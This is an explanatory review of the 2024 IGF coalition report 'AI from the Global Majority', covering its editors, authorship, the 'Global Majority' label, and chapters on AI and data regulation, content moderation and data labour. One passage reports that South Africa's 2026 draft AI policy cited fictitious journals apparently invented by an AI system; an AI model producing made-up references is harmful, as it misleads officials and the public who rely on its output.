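# "AI from the Global Majority": the 2024 Internet Governance Forum report edited by Luca Belli and Walter Britto Gaspar

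## What is the report, and who wrote it?

*AI from the Global Majority* (2024) is a collection of 25 essays, most of them about how artificial intelligence affects people in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East and how governments there might regulate it. Luca Belli and Walter Britto Gaspar, of FGV Law School in Rio de Janeiro, edited it for the Data and Artificial Intelligence Governance Coalition (the DAIG Coalition), a voluntary group within the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF). The editors use "Global Majority" to mean the peoples of those four regions, who together make up most of the world's population. They complain that these peoples bear a large share of AI's harms while others write the rules.

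### The forum and its coalitions

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly UN meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss internet policy. In 2005, the second round of the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Tunis, asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the forum, and it first met in Athens the next year. By its own description, the IGF adopts no resolutions and creates no binding treaties. It can only hope to influence the people who make decisions.

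The Athens meeting also produced the first "dynamic coalitions", groups that work on a single topic between the yearly meetings. Under the Internet Governance Forum's *Charter of the Dynamic Coalitions*, anyone may join one, whatever their views. To be recognised, a new coalition must send the IGF's secretariat an action plan and a statement of why it should exist. It also needs a mailing list, a contact person and members from at least three kinds of stakeholder group. To remain active, it must file annual reports and either meet once a year or produce an "output", which can be a document, event or project.

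The DAIG Coalition dates from April 2023, when participants at a data governance school hosted by Belli's research centre at FGV agreed that there was no suitable venue for discussing data and AI policy with a focus on the Global South. Belli chairs the coalition with Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy. The Internet Governance Forum's *Dynamic Coalition on Data and Artificial Intelligence Governance (DC-DAIG)* page lists 30 members, including officials, academics, and employees of Meta and Lenovo. Fifteen are in Brazil, nine are elsewhere in Latin America, and only one is in Africa.

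The title page calls the book the "Official Outcome" of this coalition, and puts "UN IGF" in front of the coalition's name. "Official" here means that a recognised coalition issued the book as the result of its year's work, not that the book states a UN position. A notice at the front attributes the views to the authors and says they do not necessarily reflect those of the UN Secretariat. The Internet Governance Forum's *Dynamic Coalition Branding and Specifier* prescribes this wording for all coalitions, and describes them as working "autonomously outside of the IGF decision-making structures". FGV adds its own disclaimer. The 25 chapters are separately signed, and the volume contains no joint statement or agreed list of recommendations.

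Coalition work has gained a little standing since then. In December 2025, the UN's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* made the IGF a permanent UN forum, welcomed the coalitions as part of it, and called on UN bodies to take its outcomes into account.

### How the editors put the volume together

The coalition's first report, *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability*, came out at the 2023 IGF in Kyoto, with 34 authors and the same two editors. AI sovereignty means, roughly, a country's ability to control the AI systems it relies on. In 2024 the coalition held a workshop at CPDP LatAm, which Belli directs and which is the Latin American edition of a conference on privacy and data protection. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *DAIG Activity Report 2024*, the panel wanted Global South perspectives to move from the margins of international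 debate to its centre. Belli and Gaspar write that most coalition members felt AI governance discussions underrepresented those perspectives, and this became the theme of the next report.

The editors then put out an open call to researchers and practitioners, the Internet Governance Forum's *Call for Essays on* "AI from the Global Majority". Essays had to be in English, between 1,000 and 2,500 words long, and written by no more than three authors, but they could already have been published elsewhere. The deadline was 25 August 2024. Authors submitted their papers without names and agreed to review one another's within ten days, judging novelty, theoretical soundness and presentation. Those who wanted to present their work at the IGF in Riyadh that December had to pay their own expenses.

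FGV finalised the book in November 2024, about three months after the deadline. Its Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and share it unaltered, with credit, for non-commercial purposes. Springer published a further edition in 2026. The 2024 edition shows signs of haste, such as running heads on many left-hand pages that belong to another title, *Cybersecurity in Community Networks*. The only peer review that the call describes is contributors reading each other's chapters on a short schedule, so most chapters are best read as position papers.

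Belli is professor of digital governance and regulation at FGV Law School and directs its Center for Technology and Society. He holds a doctorate in public law from Paris, sits on the Brazilian presidency's national cybersecurity committee, and wrote chapter 2 alone. Gaspar co-edited the book and wrote only chapter 1, jointly with Belli. He is a lawyer with a master's degree in public health, for which he studied how innovation, intellectual property and access to medicines interact in Brazilian policy. At the time of publication, he was a doctoral candidate in public policy at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro and a researcher at Belli's centre, where he worked on its data regulation project and on CyberBRICS.

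### The argument of chapter 1

In Chapter 1, the editors make the case for the volume. They first define the Global Majority, a term they favour because it challenges a Eurocentric view of the world. They write that almost all of these countries are former colonies of countries in the global north, which extracted resources and violently subjugated local people for centuries, and that this history explains much of present inequality. They cite no references for this account. Few readers will dispute the broad claim, though China fits it only loosely, since Western powers invaded it but never ruled the whole country.

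Belli and Gaspar's argument depends mostly on their next claim, that some colonial practices evolved into neo-colonial ones and that new forms of "digital colonialism" have joined them in recent decades. The phrase refers to the idea that foreign firms and states continue colonial patterns of extraction through their control of data, infrastructure and software. The editors openly treat this claim as a starting assumption of the volume. They cite a 2000 article by the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano on the "coloniality of power", which can support the view that colonial hierarchies outlived colonial rule but is too old to be evidence about today's AI industry. Their reference list also includes Everisto Benyera's 2021 book on data and the recolonisation of Africa, which is more relevant, but they draw no particular finding from it.

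The editors infer from digital colonialism that governments in these countries are dependent, having to shape AI policy while relying on others for the technology and lacking the transparency and accountability tools that sound regulation requires. They do support this claim, in a footnote where they say that contributors to the coalition's 2023 report found that most countries lack AI sovereignty. That finding could be right even if the colonial explanation were wrong, since a country may depend on foreign AI firms because it is small, or poor, or started late.

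The editors then discuss AI's harms. On civil and political rights, they point to governments that use AI surveillance to suppress dissent, and to facial recognition, which is often less accurate for people of colour and can lead to wrongful arrests. On work, they expect automation to displace people in economies that rely on low-skilled labour, and they worry about gig workers whose employers manage them by algorithm. They also raise bias in hiring and credit scoring. On the environment, they argue that data centres may strain local energy supplies and add to pollution in regions already vulnerable to climate change.

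This part of the chapter has no citations, figures or named cases, and most of its sentences turn on "can" or "may". Many of the harms are also familiar in rich countries; a courier in Madrid can have an algorithm for a boss too. For the argument to be about the Global Majority in particular, the burden has to fall unequally, and the editors give only brief reasons for thinking that it does. The most convincing concerns language. Developers who train a model mainly on English text may end up with a product that works poorly for speakers of other languages, and one can accept that without accepting anything about colonialism. For the rest, the evidence has to come from the later chapters, which the editors sorted into five parts:

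- *Local Approaches to Global Problems*: Belli on cybersecurity in Brazil; Sizwe Snail Ka Mtuze and colleagues on South African AI law.
- *The Emergence of Regional Solutions*: Chinasa T. Okolo on data governance in Africa; Ekaterina Martynova on the Council of Europe's AI convention.
- *Global Majority Facing AI*: Elise Racine on impact assessments that aim at reparation; Zeerak Talat and Hellina Hailu Nigatu on content moderation.
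- *Social Challenges of AI*: Amrita Sengupta and Shweta Mohandas on doctors in India; Jess Reia and colleagues on environmental costs in the United States and Brazil.
- *Foresighted Solutions for Present Problems*: Julio Gabriel Mercado on open data in the courts; Ronald Musizvingoza on synthetic data and gender.

### Where the 42 authors work

Forty-two people wrote the chapters. The author notes also describe Dennis Ramphomane, a South African advocate, whose name is not on any chapter. The 42 writers are grouped below by the institution or place of work given in those notes.

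| Place of work | Authors | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 14 | Vrije Universiteit Brussel (5), the Dutch research institute TNO (3), four other universities, two German companies |
| United States | 8 | University of Virginia (3), MIT Critical Data (2), Berkeley, Brookings, a Boston hospital |
| India | 5 | Centre for Internet and Society (3), Jawaharlal Nehru University, the research council ICRIER |
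| South Africa | 4 | two universities, legal practice |
| Brazil | 3 | FGV (2), Lutheran University of Brazil |
| China, with Macau | 3 | Zhejiang University (2), United Nations University |
| Argentina | 1 | Pontifical Catholic University of Argentina |
| Global South, country not stated | 1 | Thraets |
| Russia | 1 | Higher School of Economics |
| Unclear | 2 | none stated |

A few of these placements are inferences. Masego Morige's note lists only law degrees and candidate attorney status, but both co-authors work in South Africa. Leo Celi's note names no employer, but Celi's chapter is a case study of MIT Critical Data. Richard Ngamita founded Thraets and works "across the Global South", and the note is no more specific than that.

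On this count, 22 of the 42 authors (52 percent) worked in Europe or the United States, and 17 (40 percent) worked in Africa, Asia or Latin America. Adding the Russian author and both unclear cases to the second group would bring it to 20, still less than half. The institution with the most authors is in Brussels. No author's note lists a current post in the Middle East, one of the four regions in the editors' definition. The balance is more even by chapter. Authors based in the Global Majority wrote 11 of the 25 chapters on their own, and authors based in Europe or the United States wrote 10.

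However, place of work is a poor guide to origin, which the notes seldom include. Nigatu, a doctoral student at Berkeley, got a first degree in Addis Ababa and works on African languages. A Chilean state scholarship pays for Pablo Trigo Kramcsák's doctorate in Brussels. Ying Lin, also in Brussels, practises law in China, and Reia spent eight years at the FGV centre before moving to North America. The coalition's page lists Alice Rangel Teixeira, a doctoral candidate in Barcelona, under Brazil. A count by origin would probably look different from the table, but the notes don't contain enough information to make one.

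The Internet Governance Forum's activity report describes the contributors as scholars, activists, policymakers and practitioners "across Africa, Asia, Latin America, and the Middle East", but more than half of them work elsewhere. The call for essays asked authors to write from the perspective of Global Majority populations and set no condition on where they lived, so "from" in the title refers to a point of view that anyone could take. The practical terms of the call may have affected who contributed, since writing in English and paying for a flight to Riyadh are both easier from a well-funded university.

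Some chapters do not take up that point of view at all, and the editors explain why two of them belong. Nils Brinker and Richard Skalt write about bias in the risk management rules of the EU's AI Act. Belli and Gaspar include their chapter because of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to countries that copy them or must comply with them. They argue that legislators elsewhere should know the European model's blind spots before they borrow from it, and should write rules that suit their own conditions. They include Martynova's commentary on the Council of Europe convention because the convention's soft approach to regulation might serve as a model for the BRICS, a group of states that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Both reasons are fair, but the editors offer no comparable one for the chapter in which three TNO researchers examine how developers of large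 language models can comply with the law.

### Objections to the umbrella term

Some critics have a more basic objection to using one name for so many countries. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, grants that "Global South" helps people build solidarity, but objects that it leaves out the differences and conflicts among those countries. Png's main complicating case is China, whose firms compete with the American giants and whose government helps set technical standards. Observers describe its digital investments abroad as anything from neocolonialism to a real alternative to Western domination. The division between North and South also exists within countries, since wealthy states contain subjugated peoples. Jilani, in *The Trap of Catchalls*, complains that the label groups Qatar and Singapore with Lesotho and Yemen, and hides the opposed interests of a subsistence fisherman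 in the Niger Delta and a property tycoon in Lagos.

For *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy*, a brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners of AI ethics and policy. They found that "Global South" often implies sameness, underdevelopment and technological illiteracy. Many interviewees used it anyway, because American-centred funders and publishers respond to it. One South African interviewee said that China and South Africa both come under the label, but that "their Global South and our Global South" differ. The sample is small, and the questions were about "Global South", not the editors' term, "Global Majority". But Radiya-Dixit and Christin also warn that a similar term, "Majority World", can hide differences in the same way and may in time acquire the same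 stereotypes. They advise naming the region, country or community in question.

Belli and Gaspar anticipated part of this criticism. Their definition calls the countries highly heterogeneous, and they say that what unites them is the colonial past. That is a substantive answer, but it makes the term's usefulness depend on the historical claim, and it is less helpful for describing present-day power. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) counts both China and India in the Global Majority but describes them as challengers to the established AI powers, which is hard to reconcile with the clear dependency that the editors ascribe to the group. The new name also does little to avoid the criticism of the old one, since the editors switch between "global majority" and "global south" within a single paragraph.

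Some contributors use the label more than others. In the first two parts, most write about a named country or region, much as Radiya-Dixit and Christin would advise. In the third part, all six chapter titles include "Global Majority", "Majority World" or some form of North and South.

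## What does the report say about these countries' capacity to regulate AI?

In 2020, Brazil rose from 71st to 18th place in the Global Cybersecurity Index, which the UN's telecommunications agency compiles. Belli notes this in a footnote to chapter 2 and credits Brazil's rise in such rankings to its many sector-specific cybersecurity regulations. He then describes poor compliance with data security rules and a lack of coordination among regulators, response teams and military bodies, neither of which the rankings reflect.

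Other chapters in Belli and Gaspar's volume reach similar conclusions about other countries. Governments can write rules on AI and data, or borrow them from Europe, faster than they can find the staff, money and expertise to enforce them. Since the book came out, Brazil and South Africa have struggled even to write such rules.

### Brazil and Chile

Bill 2338/2023 is Brazil's main proposal for a general AI law. It takes its definition of an AI system largely from the EU's AI Act and the OECD, and it makes cybersecurity one of the principles of AI regulation. Belli criticizes the bill for describing the resulting duties with words like "appropriate", which he says can mean literally anything. Article 17 requires "appropriate" security measures throughout an AI system's life, article 18 requires tests for "appropriate" levels of reliability and safety, and article 32 requires "appropriate"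 levels of security, which developers must assess through "appropriate" methods.

He doesn't want the flexible wording removed, since it lets the law keep up with the technology. But someone has to turn it into technical standards or detailed regulations. The EU gives this job to its standardisation bodies. Until someone in Brazil does it, companies can't know in advance whether they comply, and a regulator will find it hard to prove a violation.

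The bill's sponsors want to bring Brazil's sectoral regulators together in a national AI governance system, with the data protection authority, the ANPD, as coordinator. Trigo Kramcsák and colleagues recount in chapter 6 that the ANPD issued an opinion on the bill, arguing that it should lead because AI rules would overlap with Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD. Legislators then amended the bill to put it in charge. Belli finds the choice understandable but calls it "a risky gamble", because the ANPD barely copes with the work it already has.

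These two positions are compatible. The ANPD has a good case on legal fit, because a bank that uses AI to screen loan applicants is processing personal data, which would involve the ANPD whichever body led. Belli's concern is capacity, and a good legal fit would not give the ANPD more staff. However, he gives no staffing or budget figures. His evidence is the ANPD's record on data security, where he finds no oversight in its first four years, no binding rules except one on reporting incidents, and no sanctions.

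The last of these claims is too strong. In October 2023, the ANPD published warnings against two public health bodies, one in São Paulo and one in Santa Catarina, for breaches of the LGPD that included article 49, which Belli himself quotes and which requires systems to be secure. A warning is the law's mildest penalty, though, so these cases only slightly weaken his argument. He is also rather hard on the incident reporting rule, which he calls absurd because it deals with "the communication of the tragedy" instead of preventing it. A regulator with few inspectors may learn about most security failures only because companies have to report them.

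Belli's figure for the size of the problem also needs care. He writes that Brazil registered 103 billion cyberattacks in 2023, citing a book that he and colleagues published that year. His reference list also includes a CNN Brasil story from October 2024 whose headline puts the number at 1,379 attacks a minute, or about 725 million a year. The first figure is some 140 times the second, so they must measure different things. A count in the billions probably includes every automated probe that a firewall blocks. Neither figure shows how many attacks succeeded, which would be a better measure of how well Brazilian organisations protect their data.

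Belli recommends a national cybersecurity agency to lead a new system for government bodies and a network for everyone else. He discloses that he sits on the presidential committee drafting the proposal. Brazil already has an interministerial committee that is supposed to coordinate information security, but he says it has not managed a single concrete initiative, which is a reason to doubt his plan. A new agency would need powers and money that the committee lacked.

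Two years later, Brazil still has no AI law. The Senate has passed the bill, but the lower house was still discussing it on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). In June, the president of the lower house explained that deputies were still drafting their text and had to talk to the Senate before it could advance, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by July deputies had postponed the vote until after the October elections, while companies faced immediate and strict AI requirements from the electoral court. This is close to the fragmentation that Belli described, because a court is making its own AI rules for one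 area while the general law is still pending.

His doubt about the ANPD hasn't been tested, because the ANPD has no AI system to coordinate yet. In September 2025, the government issued a provisional measure that made the ANPD a full regulatory agency, which partly achieves the reform he wanted.

In Chile, Bill 16821-19 would have a technical advisory council guide the science ministry on AI and a data protection agency enforce the law. That agency did not exist when Trigo Kramcsák and two colleagues wrote about the bill. Chile published the law that creates it, No. 21,719, in December 2024, a few weeks after FGV finalised the book. The new agency would have to learn data protection and AI oversight at the same time, whereas Brazil would give AI to an existing but overstretched regulator. Trigo Kramcsák and colleagues ask whether data protection authorities have the expertise and resources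 for AI, and they warn that tight public budgets could weaken these authorities, but they give no data to answer the question for either country. Their recommendations (clearer mandates, more funding, public consultation and regional cooperation) are sensible but would suit almost any regulator.

### South Africa's AI policy

In chapter 3, Snail Ka Mtuze and colleagues follow South Africa's attempts to produce an AI policy in 2024. In April, the communications department published a draft strategy as a 53-page discussion document. The draft divided the work into four one-year phases, the first of which was already over when it was published: formulating strategies in 2023, testing initiatives in 2024, expanding them in 2025 and taking them to national scale in 2026.

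The department followed it in August 2024 with a National AI Policy Framework, which the government intended as a basis for regulations and perhaps an AI Act. The framework has 12 components, including training, digital infrastructure, privacy, bias and human control of AI. The authors suspect that officials rushed it out because they had seen the strategy's deficiencies. They conclude that South Africa "does not seem adequately prepared" for AI, and blame missing policies, undefined laws and long documents without clear directives.

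The paper relies heavily on commentary for this verdict. The harshest criticism of the strategy comes from a LinkedIn article by Lucien Pierce, who found it full of jargon and unfinished thoughts and preferred Rwanda's shorter, more practical policy. Pierce thought the 12-month deadlines impossible. He also noted that the rollout depended on a national AI institute whose website nobody had updated since March 2023. A second critic, Seth Thorne of the news site BusinessTech, pointed out that the drafters had considered where training data would come from but not computing power. The praise for the strategy, and most of the assessment of the August framework, comes from notes on the website of a law firm, Werksmans. The paper states that the framework met with less criticism than the strategy, but cites nothing to show how widely the framework had been reviewed.

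None of these sources measures capacity in terms of inspectors, budgets or cases. "AI from the Global Majority" describes existing South African legislation as having only limited relevance to AI. This may understate the legislation's value, because South Africa has a regulator willing to fine a government department, which is a better start than many countries have. Okolo reports in chapter 7 that in July 2023 the country's Information Regulator fined the justice department 5 million rand (about $273,000) for failing to secure its systems against a ransomware attack and to notify people properly afterwards.

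Later events in South Africa support that verdict more strongly than any of the evidence cited for it. The government published a draft National AI Policy on 10 April 2026 for two months of public comment. Within about two weeks, News24 journalists found that several of the academic journals in the draft's reference list were "completely fictitious", apparently invented by an AI system, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he conceded that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility. He later explained that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography", a remark that Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) uses as its title.

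The redraft of South Africa's AI policy is due before cabinet by March 2027, months later than the government had promised, and the public can comment only after that, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026). In late November, the officials responsible told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new text. MPs are now considering a dedicated AI Act, according to Whitehead's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026). Pierce was right about the timetable, since the original plan was to take AI initiatives to national scale in 2026.

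### The RICE framework for African data laws

In chapter 7, Chinasa T. Okolo, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, covers Africa as a whole. She concentrates on data protection because AI systems depend on data and most African countries already have data protection laws. By October 2024, 38 of the African Union's 55 member states had one. (She writes that 19 states lack one, but the number should be 17.) Cabo Verde passed the first in 2001, and 26 of the 38 date from the past decade.

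Okolo describes the 38 laws as very uneven in strength. She doesn't grade them, and her evidence is mostly about enforcement. Some of it is encouraging. Angola's authority fined the mobile operator Africell $150,000 for collecting customers' data without authorisation. In 2023, Kenya's authority fined four companies a total of more than 14 million shillings for offences that included harassment by lending apps and the posting of children's pictures. But in Nigeria, data from the national identity system went on sale on illicit websites for 100 naira (about six US cents) a record, and months later it was unclear what the regulator had done. Across the continent, offenders often ignore enforcement notices, and there is little information on whether they pay their fines.

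Her proposal is the RICE framework, named after its four parts:

- *Reformation*: The African Union, the regional economic blocs and national governments review their data laws, then revise the rules for sectors such as health, education and agriculture to match. Local expert groups advise them.
- *Integration*: Governments and blocs explain the law to the organisations that must follow it. They also pay universities and civil society groups to inform the public and to research what each country needs, so that lawmakers depend less on the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, as a template.
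- *Cooperation*: The African Union leads a new effort to align national laws, consulting the blocs and governments along the way, and links the national data protection authorities in one network.
- *Enforcement*: The African Union sets up a continental supervisory authority to act on violations, and helps countries without a data protection office to create one.

Okolo would also have the reformed laws protect data workers, the people who label and moderate data.

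The framework identifies the right problem, but it is vaguest about enforcement, the part that needs the most money and authority. Okolo doesn't say who would pay for the supervisory authority, what penalties it could impose, or why 55 governments would let it impose them. The African Union's 2014 convention on cybersecurity and data protection is a discouraging precedent. It took nine years to enter into force, and Okolo says few countries have used it as a template.

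For this reason she wants the regional blocs to go first, which would also help states that lack the staff to draft a law alone. This is more realistic than waiting for a continental law, but three of the six blocs she names have never proposed any data rules, and several share members. She concedes that the countries within a bloc may fail to agree. She also lists other demands on the same money and attention, including electricity, schooling and armed conflict.

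African governments have continued to draft AI policies since then. Snail Ka Mtuze and colleagues cite a count of nine African states with AI policy frameworks in March 2024, two of which had set up accompanying institutions. By July 2025, 13 had AI strategies or draft policies, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, by Okolo and Mubarak Raji, although the two counts may use different definitions. The African Union's July 2024 AI strategy is non-binding. Okolo and Raji also describe AI bills pending in Nigeria and Kenya, and critics of the Kenyan bill say it lacks an effective enforcement mechanism. AI law in Africa seems to be following the same course as data protection law, with rules written well before governments have the means to apply them.

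### Copying the EU's AI Act

Countries that copy legal texts usually copy them from European law. Brazil modelled the LGPD on the GDPR, and the EU's AI Act has shaped the AI bills in Brazil and Chile. In chapter 5, Brinker and Skalt examine a weakness in the AI Act that countries would import if they copied it.

Brinker and Skalt discuss article 9, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Companies may sell these systems if they continuously identify, evaluate and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable". Companies do this assessment themselves, and Brinker and Skalt argue that they will tend to neglect third parties, who neither make nor use the system but are affected by it, such as a job applicant ranked by an employer's software.

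Brinker and Skalt argue that assessing risk takes judgement, especially for harms that are hard to quantify. The company making the judgement wants its product on the market. The law gives it little guidance, since "fundamental rights" is too abstract to turn into a list of things to check, and engineers seldom have training in the subject. Even an honest company will overlook harms that are obvious only to the people who suffer them. Brinker and Skalt compare lawmakers to an employer whose staff have their own interests and do the minimum unless someone supervises them diligently.

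That minimum then becomes the norm. Courts can rule out the worst practices, but they don't look for the best one, and the committees that write technical standards start from what companies already do. The report's example is the cookie banner. Under the GDPR, consent must be voluntary, informed and unambiguous. Websites responded by pre-ticking boxes or treating continued browsing as consent. Courts took years to deal with even these plainly unlawful designs, and few people who click "accept" today know what they have accepted.

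The analogy works well for delay but less well for third parties, because a cookie banner misleads the website's own visitors. If anything, this difference strengthens Brinker and Skalt's case, since a visitor can see the banner and complain, while a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. It is harder to say how bad the problem will be. Manufacturers of many products in the EU also assess their own risks, under the kind of product safety law that the AI Act builds on, and detailed standards and the threat of lawsuits keep most of them careful. Brinker and Skalt wrote before any company had to comply with article 9, so they had no real assessments to examine and based their prediction on incentives.

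They want market surveillance authorities to specify which risks count, standards bodies to give civil society a proper say, and affected groups to publicise the harms that companies overlook, but they don't conclude that the EU should scrap self-assessment. All of these proposals require institutions. A country that copies article 9 can have self-assessment immediately, but it must build the supervision separately, and the contributors on Brazil, Chile and Africa describe regulators that are overworked, brand new or absent. Belli's objection to "appropriate" security in Brazil's bill concerns the same problem, because the company decides what "appropriate" means until someone with authority and expertise disagrees.

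*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* cites several critics of the Brussels effect, who argue that EU rules in general suit poorer countries badly because their social norms, economies and enforcement capacity differ. The EU also has no single model of enforcement to copy, since some member states rely on their data protection authorities to supervise AI while others are setting up new bodies. Spain, which Trigo Kramcsák and colleagues consider the strongest European influence on Latin America, was the first to create a separate AI agency. The African Union's strategy is more independent. It sorts risks by the kind of harm they could do to African societies, including environmental damage and the loss of local knowledge, instead of by the EU's levels of severity, but it has no means of enforcement.

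In chapter 9, Martynova explains that the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, lets each state choose how to regulate private companies, so a government could join without taking on much new enforcement. In chapter 16, Qiao-Franco and Javadi argue that traditional arms control fails for AI with both civilian and military uses, because software crosses borders almost without trace. They also argue that the export restrictions richer states use instead deepen the divide with poorer ones.

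## What does it say about data, labour and environmental costs?

Six chapters of Belli and Gaspar's volume deal with the data, work and energy that go into AI. Only one, on doctors in India, reports original data. The rest review existing research, analyse policy or argue from theory.

### Harmful content and neglected languages

In chapter 13, which is mostly a review, Talat and Nigatu ask why people in these countries see more harmful material online. Platforms moderate with software and human reviewers, and both work badly outside a few languages. Researchers have paid little attention to non-European languages, so developers lack the data to train good detection software. Human moderation is also uneven. According to Talat and Nigatu, Meta spent 87 percent of its moderation time on posts in the United States in 2020, when 90 percent of its users lived outside the US and Canada. People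 who post abusive material notice that nobody enforces the rules and post more of it. Developers then scrape this material to train language models, which can pick up the abuse.

They compare the 89.2 percent of YouTube's human moderators who work in English with the 67 percent of its videos that are only in other languages. The first number comes from a 2023 report that Google wrote to comply with EU law, and the second from a Pew study of popular channels in one week of 2019. There is probably a gap, but we can't tell how large it is from these numbers.

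Their best evidence comes from Nigatu's earlier research on Ethiopian women who use YouTube. A migrant domestic worker and a software engineer living in the United States found the same kinds of rule-breaking videos when they searched in their own language. This suggests that language matters more than location. The domestic worker had been looking for medical advice, which deleting the videos would not have provided.

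Talat and Nigatu blame exploitation by large technology companies, which they compare to colonial rule. Commercial incentives could produce much the same pattern, because advertisers pay less to reach speakers of Amharic and platforms therefore spend less on protecting them. More moderation is not always better. Facebook once removed a post of village children swimming in a pond under its rule on child nudity, although swimming naked was normal there. Talat and Nigatu therefore oppose a single policy for everyone. They also object to the volume's title because they see the "Global Majority" as many groups with different needs.

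A court in Nairobi is considering a case about the gravest harm they mention, physical violence incited on Facebook. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes a suit in which two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022. The father of one of the Ethiopians, a chemistry professor, was shot dead outside his home three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026.

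### The moderators' lawsuits in Kenya

Technology companies hire people in Africa, South America and Asia, often through contractors, to moderate content. Talat and Nigatu describe the work as traumatic and badly paid. Some of these workers label data that helps keep ChatGPT from producing abusive text, yet ChatGPT works poorly in many African languages and was not available in Ethiopia until November 2023.

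Okolo mentions in chapter 7 that data workers in Kenya have sued Facebook over working conditions and unfair dismissal, and that content moderators have formed unions in Kenya and Nigeria, as well as one for the whole continent. She covers this in a few lines and relies on a news story for the lawsuits, so readers will need other sources for the details.

The main contractor was Sama, a San Francisco company with a large operation in Nairobi. It provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued in May 2022 over having to watch shocking material. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that 43 more moderators went to court in March 2023. They argued that Meta was responsible for their conditions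 because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it.

Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* covers a suit by other former moderators, who seek an average of 120 million shillings each. One of them accuses Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of intimidation and of dismissing anyone who did not conform. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability, though the groups may overlap.

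Four and a half years after Motaung sued, there is still no agreement on who is accountable for the damage that moderators say the job did to them. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) described the dispute as continuing in mid-November.

Sama announced in April that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract that it had tried to keep, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The lawsuits may not be the reason, but the layoffs help to explain why Kenya's government, which wants outsourcing jobs, has in Gathimba's view effectively taken Meta's side. A country with working courts may still hesitate to use them against a large customer, which is a more concrete picture of dependence than the editors give in their remarks on digital colonialism.

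### Paying people for their data

In chapter 18, Avantika Tewari, a doctoral candidate at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, argues against treating personal data as property and paying its owners. This is a popular remedy for what many critics call data extraction, where companies collect data from people who gain little of the value made from it. Tewari's argument is theoretical and draws on Marx, with Indian policy as its main example.

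It centres on the "prosumer", someone who both produces and consumes. A person watching videos on a phone is a prosumer, because the viewing generates data that a platform can profit from or use to train AI. Supporters of data ownership conclude that the viewer deserves a share. Tewari replies that this treats everyone as the same kind of producer. It makes a food courier and the customer who orders dinner both owners of data, and leaves out the differences in their pay and power. It also leaves out the labellers and moderators who make the data usable.

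Tewari's clearest example is traffic data, which couriers and ride-hailing drivers generate as they work and platforms use to plan routes and predict demand. Because the data doesn't identify anyone, governments and companies treat it as a public resource, and the drivers get nothing for it. According to Tewari, the Indian government opens up such data partly to build "national champions", domestic firms that can compete abroad.

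Tewari concludes that talk of "digital sovereignty" can strengthen the market in data, because domestic firms may profit from the same badly paid work. This is awkward for the coalition, whose first report had AI sovereignty in its title.

The argument works well against data payments as a substitute for wages. It is less convincing against data rights in general, since a driver who can see a platform's records of her trips can more easily contest her pay. Tewari wants collective control over digital production but doesn't describe an institution that could exercise it.

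### Doctors in India and judges in China

AI also makes demands on skilled workers. In chapter 19, Sengupta and Mohandas of India's Centre for Internet and Society report on a survey of 150 medical practitioners and researchers, and on interviews with five doctors and ten technology companies. They conducted the survey and interviews between January and April 2024 as part of a larger study with 500 survey respondents and 18 interviews.

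Most of the survey respondents' involvement with AI was in research, especially on early disease detection and drug discovery. Doctors said in interviews that AI was not yet widespread in their daily work and was mostly limited to private hospitals. Nearly 60 percent of survey respondents named a lack of training as a barrier, 38 percent a lack of resources and infrastructure, and about 25 percent extra data management. Interviewees from civil society groups said that doctors had to digitise and label records on top of their clinical work, and paid out of their own pockets to keep the data secure. Doctors must also check the software's results.

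However, 41 percent thought AI could be fairly beneficial, and respondents most often named saving time as a benefit. AI might take up doctors' time now and save it later, or take up time for some doctors and save it for others. Sengupta and Mohandas can't distinguish between these possibilities because they didn't measure working hours. They don't explain how they chose the respondents either. Their evidence also conflicts on whether doctors help design the systems. Civil society interviewees said doctors seldom did, while the doctors said they had worked with startups. Still, India has only one doctor for every 1,500 people, so their advice to introduce AI where it disrupts existing work least is sensible.

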